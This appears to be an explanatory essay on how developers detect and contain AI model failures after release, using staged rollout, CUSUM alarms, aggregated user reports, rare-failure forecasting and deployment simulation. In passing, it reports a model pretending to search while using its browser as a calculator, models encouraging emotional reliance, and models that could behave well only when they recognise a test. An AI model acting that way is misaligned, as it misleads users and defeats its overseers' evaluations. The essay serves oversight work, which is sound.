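A small first stage helps only if it lasts long enough for the alarm to go off. At 5% release, the developer can expect about one report every seven days, so a one-week first stage has only a 9% chance of producing the three reports needed to trigger the alarm. Otherwise, the developer would probably see no reason for concern and release the faulty model to everyone.

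The first stage would have to last 42 days to have a 95% chance of raising an alarm. Starting with 20% of the traffic would shorten that to 11 days, but would raise the expected total number of failures from 345 to 480. A developer in a hurry may reasonably prefer the larger, shorter stage. A stage that is both small and short has little quasi-option value, because the developer decides before learning much.

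### When only 100 failures are acceptable

If the developer can repair most of the harm, 345 failures may be tolerable. Suppose instead that nobody can undo a failure and the developer will accept no more than 100.

Neither staged release nor better detection can meet that limit alone. About 300 failures precede the third report however few users the developer starts with. Even if the developer learned of the first failure at once, 900 more would follow during a three-day response at full release. Combining a 5% release with five times as much reporting gives an average of 105 failures. Also cutting the response to three hours would lower the average to 62, but because the timing of reports varies, there would still be about a 13% chance of exceeding 100.

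Prevention therefore has to do most of the work. If a fault might go unnoticed for 30 days at full release, people will use the model 300 million times in that period. To keep failures below 100, the rate must be under 1 in 3 million, and by the rule of three the developer needs about 9 million clean tests to show that. The general formula is

tests needed = 3 × daily uses × days until containment ÷ acceptable failures

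A developer confident of stopping any fault within three days needs 900,000 tests. One whose monitoring might take 182 days, the shortest estimate for Claude's intrusion of January 2026, needs about 55 million. Restricting use reduces the number needed, and at 5% release, 450,000 clean tests would cover 30 days.

These numbers hold only if no test fails. If one does, the developer needs about 14 million tests to support the same claim. If the developer changes the model to fix the fault, the earlier results may not apply to the new version.

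### Separating a fault from ordinary complaints

Users also complain about good answers. If they send one mistaken report a day, an alarm that sounds at every third report will go off every three days even when the model has no fault.

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a better rule for factory inspectors, called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It is a form of sequential testing, which checks evidence as it arrives instead of once at the end. Each day, a developer using CUSUM adds the number of reports to a running score and subtracts a fixed allowance, but never lets the score fall below zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

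In the example, a fully released model draws one report a day if it has no fault and four if it does, three of them genuine. The allowance of 2 is between these two rates. The score therefore climbs by about 2 a day if there is a fault and otherwise keeps dropping back to zero. The table gives the averages, assuming reports arrive independently.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Time to notice the fault | Failures before the alarm |
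|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 days | 1.7 days | 500 |
| 3 | 5 months | 2.1 days | 630 |
| 5 | 5 years | 3.1 days | 930 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 5 makes false alarms very rare but allows about 430 more failures. For an error that the developer can easily correct, the higher threshold is probably better, since staff who face frequent false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. For irreversible harm, the lower threshold is better, because preventing those failures matters much more than avoiding an unnecessary investigation every six weeks.

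CUSUM can also catch a slow rise, such as the 3% monthly increase in signs of psychosis that never triggered a report in the earlier example. Suppose that each month the developer adds to a running total the amount by which the share of users showing these signs exceeds 105% of its starting level. The total passes 10% of the starting level in the fourth month.

### Finding harm in users' reports

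*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether a fault affects some groups more than others, which a total count of reports can't show. The tests compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. A group that makes up 10% of users but 25% of reports may be suffering more harm than others.

In one of their tests, an imaginary gambler bets that each new report will come from a particular group. If the group isn't over-represented, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by ten is at most 10%. A large gain is therefore evidence of a problem, and the developer can check after every report without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. Testing many groups at once requires a larger gain. With 29 groups, the stake must grow 290-fold to keep the total risk at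 10%.

Dai and colleagues applied three such tests to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination in 2021. All three flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The alarm would have come after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April, depending on the test and the size of the excess it was set to detect. The analysis was retrospective and included only reports that mentioned myocarditis, so to run it in early 2021 somebody would first have had to suspect that condition, perhaps from doctors' published cases.

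The tests were much slower on mortgage data. Dai and colleagues used data on 183,000 rejected applicants and simulated which of them would complain. When they looked for a group over-represented by at least 20%, the tests needed between 60 and about 2,000 reports on average to raise an alarm. When they required an 80% excess, the average ranged from 935 to nearly 30,000, and one test never raised an alarm within 40,000 reports under one pattern of complaints.

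The result also depended on who chose to complain. In one simulation, applicants in worse financial health complained more often, although the harm being studied was the rejection of financially healthy applicants. One test then flagged groups whose average risk of that harm was only 5% above normal. A developer can partly allow for differences in how readily groups report harm. If no group reports harm more than 25% more readily than average, a group over-represented by 75% among complaints must be suffering at least 40% more harm than average.

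For AI models, these tests would be most useful for finding faults that affect some users more than others, such as an error about a medicine that mostly older people take. They would miss a fault that harms every group equally, because each group's share would stay the same. A developer therefore needs to watch the total as well.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that many reporting systems handle each complaint separately instead of combining them in this way, and have had little effect beyond the individual complaint. For example, three help desk employees could each close a complaint about a wrong dose without anyone noticing the pattern.

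### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Few developers can run 9 million tests for every kind of failure, so researchers have looked for ways to learn about rare failures from smaller samples. A model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly look safe in a single test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful answer and study how the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows.

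Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will fall by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest queries in the sample.

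The tests covered requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

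A factor of ten is still a wide margin. If the forecast is 100 failures, the true number could be 1,000. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation, although a model can give the same dangerous advice in many different words.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) avoided that shortcut in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated testing. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

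Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to the questions instead of the answers. They found which versions of a school maths problem a model tended to get wrong, then tested those versions more often, which cut the number of tests by a factor of up to 156. But the method relies on failures already found, so if the first tests find none, there is no basis for choosing which versions to test more often.

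*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outsiders can use because it needs only a model's answers. With as few as 200 tests, it estimated how often models produced extremely long output, which wastes computing power. However, it generates its prompts mathematically, and they don't represent what people ask. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results can be used to compare models but don't estimate how often a failure will occur in use.

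### Tests that resemble real use

The rule of three has the same limitation. Its estimate of the failure rate applies only to the kind of questions in the test, which may differ from those people ask. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often they cause failures. Developers who look for faults choose difficult or suspicious questions, so the share that fail is weak evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

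The number of faults is a poor guide too. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

Before releasing some models, OpenAI now tests them on conversations that users had with an earlier model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the earlier model's last reply from each conversation and had the new model write another. An AI grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how the model would behave after release. Once the model was released, the same grader checked its actual conversations to measure how accurate the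 forecasts were.

The forecasts were usually close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

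Some errors were much larger. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. It also predicted that 10.6 replies per 100,000 would encourage emotional reliance, and the actual rate was 32.1. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one. It was more useful for misbehaviours whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

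Realistic tests are also harder for a model to recognise. When the researchers asked a model to identify tests, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of conventional ones. It labelled about 5% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass millions of conventional tests and still behave badly once deployed.

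OpenAI estimates that the simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, but the limit of 100 irreversible failures required a rate 15 times lower than that. For failures this rare, a developer has to combine realistic tests with deliberate searches for dangerous cases.

### Clustered failures and missing reports

The rule of three also assumes that each test provides new information. Suppose the 100,000 tests were 1,000 questions asked 100 times each. If failure depends entirely on the question, the developer has only 1,000 independent tests, and the limit rises to 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 failures a day.

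Failures do cluster like this. Kim and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's small open models thousands of versions of a problem about coloured balls. About 82% of its wrong answers came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. Angell and colleagues found one harmful request for which a small change in wording raised a model's chance of complying from about one in a million to 19%. A developer with a fixed testing budget should therefore test many different questions before repeating any.

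The first group of users can be unrepresentative for the same reason. If a fault appears only in Portuguese and the developer starts with users in Canada, a month without problems is little evidence that the model will work well in Brazil. The developer would avoid this by choosing the first users at random from everyone who will eventually get the model.

The share of failures that users report may be the least certain number in the example. Users have little reason to complain about an answer that flatters them. If they report only one failure in 10,000, about 30,000 failures occur before the third report, and the alarm takes 100 days at full release. Reviewers could estimate the share by checking a random sample of conversations for failures and counting how many users had reported. But this fault is so rare that a million conversations would contain only about 30 failures, too few to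 measure a reporting rate of 1%. A developer may have to use the reporting rate for a more common fault and assume that the two rates are similar.

### Harms that take years to appear

So far the example has assumed that users notice a failure as soon as it happens. If the harm takes D days to appear, the expected total becomes

k/q + λ(D + L)

With a delay of 90 days, the total rises from 1,200 to 28,200 at full release, but only from 345 to 1,695 at 5% release. Staged release is therefore much more valuable for delayed harms, provided the first stage lasts longer than the delay. The first stage would have to last 132 days instead of 42 to give a 95% chance of an alarm.

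In medicine, these delays can last decades. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women DES, a synthetic hormone. In 1971 Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer reported in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* that seven of eight young women with a rare cancer had mothers who took DES while pregnant with them. A trial that ended at birth could not have revealed this link.

Withdrawing a drug can take years even after the first report of an adverse reaction. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found a median of six years between that first report and the first withdrawal in any country. For the middle half of the drugs, the interval was between one and 15 years. It had not consistently shortened over the decades. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide.

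These figures cover only withdrawn drugs and leave out the time before the first report. Part of the delay may have been justified, since one patient's reaction is rarely enough to prove that the drug was responsible, and withdrawing a useful drug harms other patients. An AI developer can replace a hosted model much faster than a regulator can withdraw a drug, but may find it just as hard to prove what caused a harm. If a model gradually made some users more dependent on it, the first complaints would look much like problems people have anyway.

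A six-year delay at 300 failures a day would mean about 657,000 failures. A developer who suspects a delayed harm should therefore look for earlier signs of it, as a doctor measures blood pressure rather than waiting for a stroke. For emotional dependence, one possible sign is a steady rise in the hours a user spends with the model each week. Before relying on this sign, the developer would need evidence that it predicts later harm.

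### Preparing the response in advance

For harms that appear quickly, the easiest delay to shorten is often the one between detecting the harm and responding to it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer can block particular users, limit how often people use a deployed model, remove a feature, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. The developer can also restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, if that version is still available and safe. None of these measures works for open-weight models.

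Restricting use of the model while staff investigate can prevent most of the harm that would otherwise occur during the response. Suppose the developer can cut use by 80% within an hour of the alarm but needs the full three days to find and fix the fault. About 190 failures then occur during the response instead of 900.

Partial measures also make it easier to balance early detection against false alarms. A developer could limit use when the CUSUM score reaches 2 and withdraw the model only when it reaches 5. False alarms at the lower threshold would be fairly frequent, but each would inconvenience users only temporarily. Limiting use also reduces the number of reports, so confirming the fault takes more days. The developer should adjust the daily allowance to account for the fewer reports.

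O'Brien and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will trigger each measure and who can order it. In one of their imagined incidents, a company finds criminals misusing its model and limits use for everyone except customers on a list it has already made, such as emergency services. Without that list, staff would have to choose between leaving the criminals with access and cutting off an ambulance service. Customers also need a fallback, such as another model or a manual procedure, and their contracts need to allow the developer to interrupt the service.

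Developers may still hesitate, because an interruption costs money and can send customers to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues suggest industry-wide standards, so that the most careful company doesn't lose business by acting first.

### The privacy cost of closer monitoring

Instead of relying on users' reports, a developer can search users' conversations for failures. Suppose an automatic monitor catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations, and sends everything it flags to human reviewers. If the reviewers work quickly, the alarm comes after about four failures instead of 300. But with 10 million conversations a day, they would also read about 10,000 a day in which nothing had gone wrong, or roughly 42 for every failure they found, and some of these would include private details about users' illnesses, marriages or money.

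If the developer runs the same monitor on a random 5% of conversations, reviewers read about 500 harmless ones a day instead of 10,000, but the alarm comes after about 75 failures instead of 4. When an error is easy to correct, the extra failures are probably worth accepting to keep 9,500 more conversations a day private. The case for checking every conversation is stronger when the harm is irreversible, at least in the first weeks.

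Privacy rules also limit which faults a developer can find. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats and business accounts. These protections are reasonable, but the forecasts could miss a fault that appears mainly in the excluded conversations. People may be especially likely to use temporary chats for subjects where a wrong answer does the most harm.

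Outside researchers see even less, because developers usually can't share users' conversations with them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to make public. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough for an outsider to notice a large rise in a common fault without reading private messages. However, the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and people's use of AI has changed since then.
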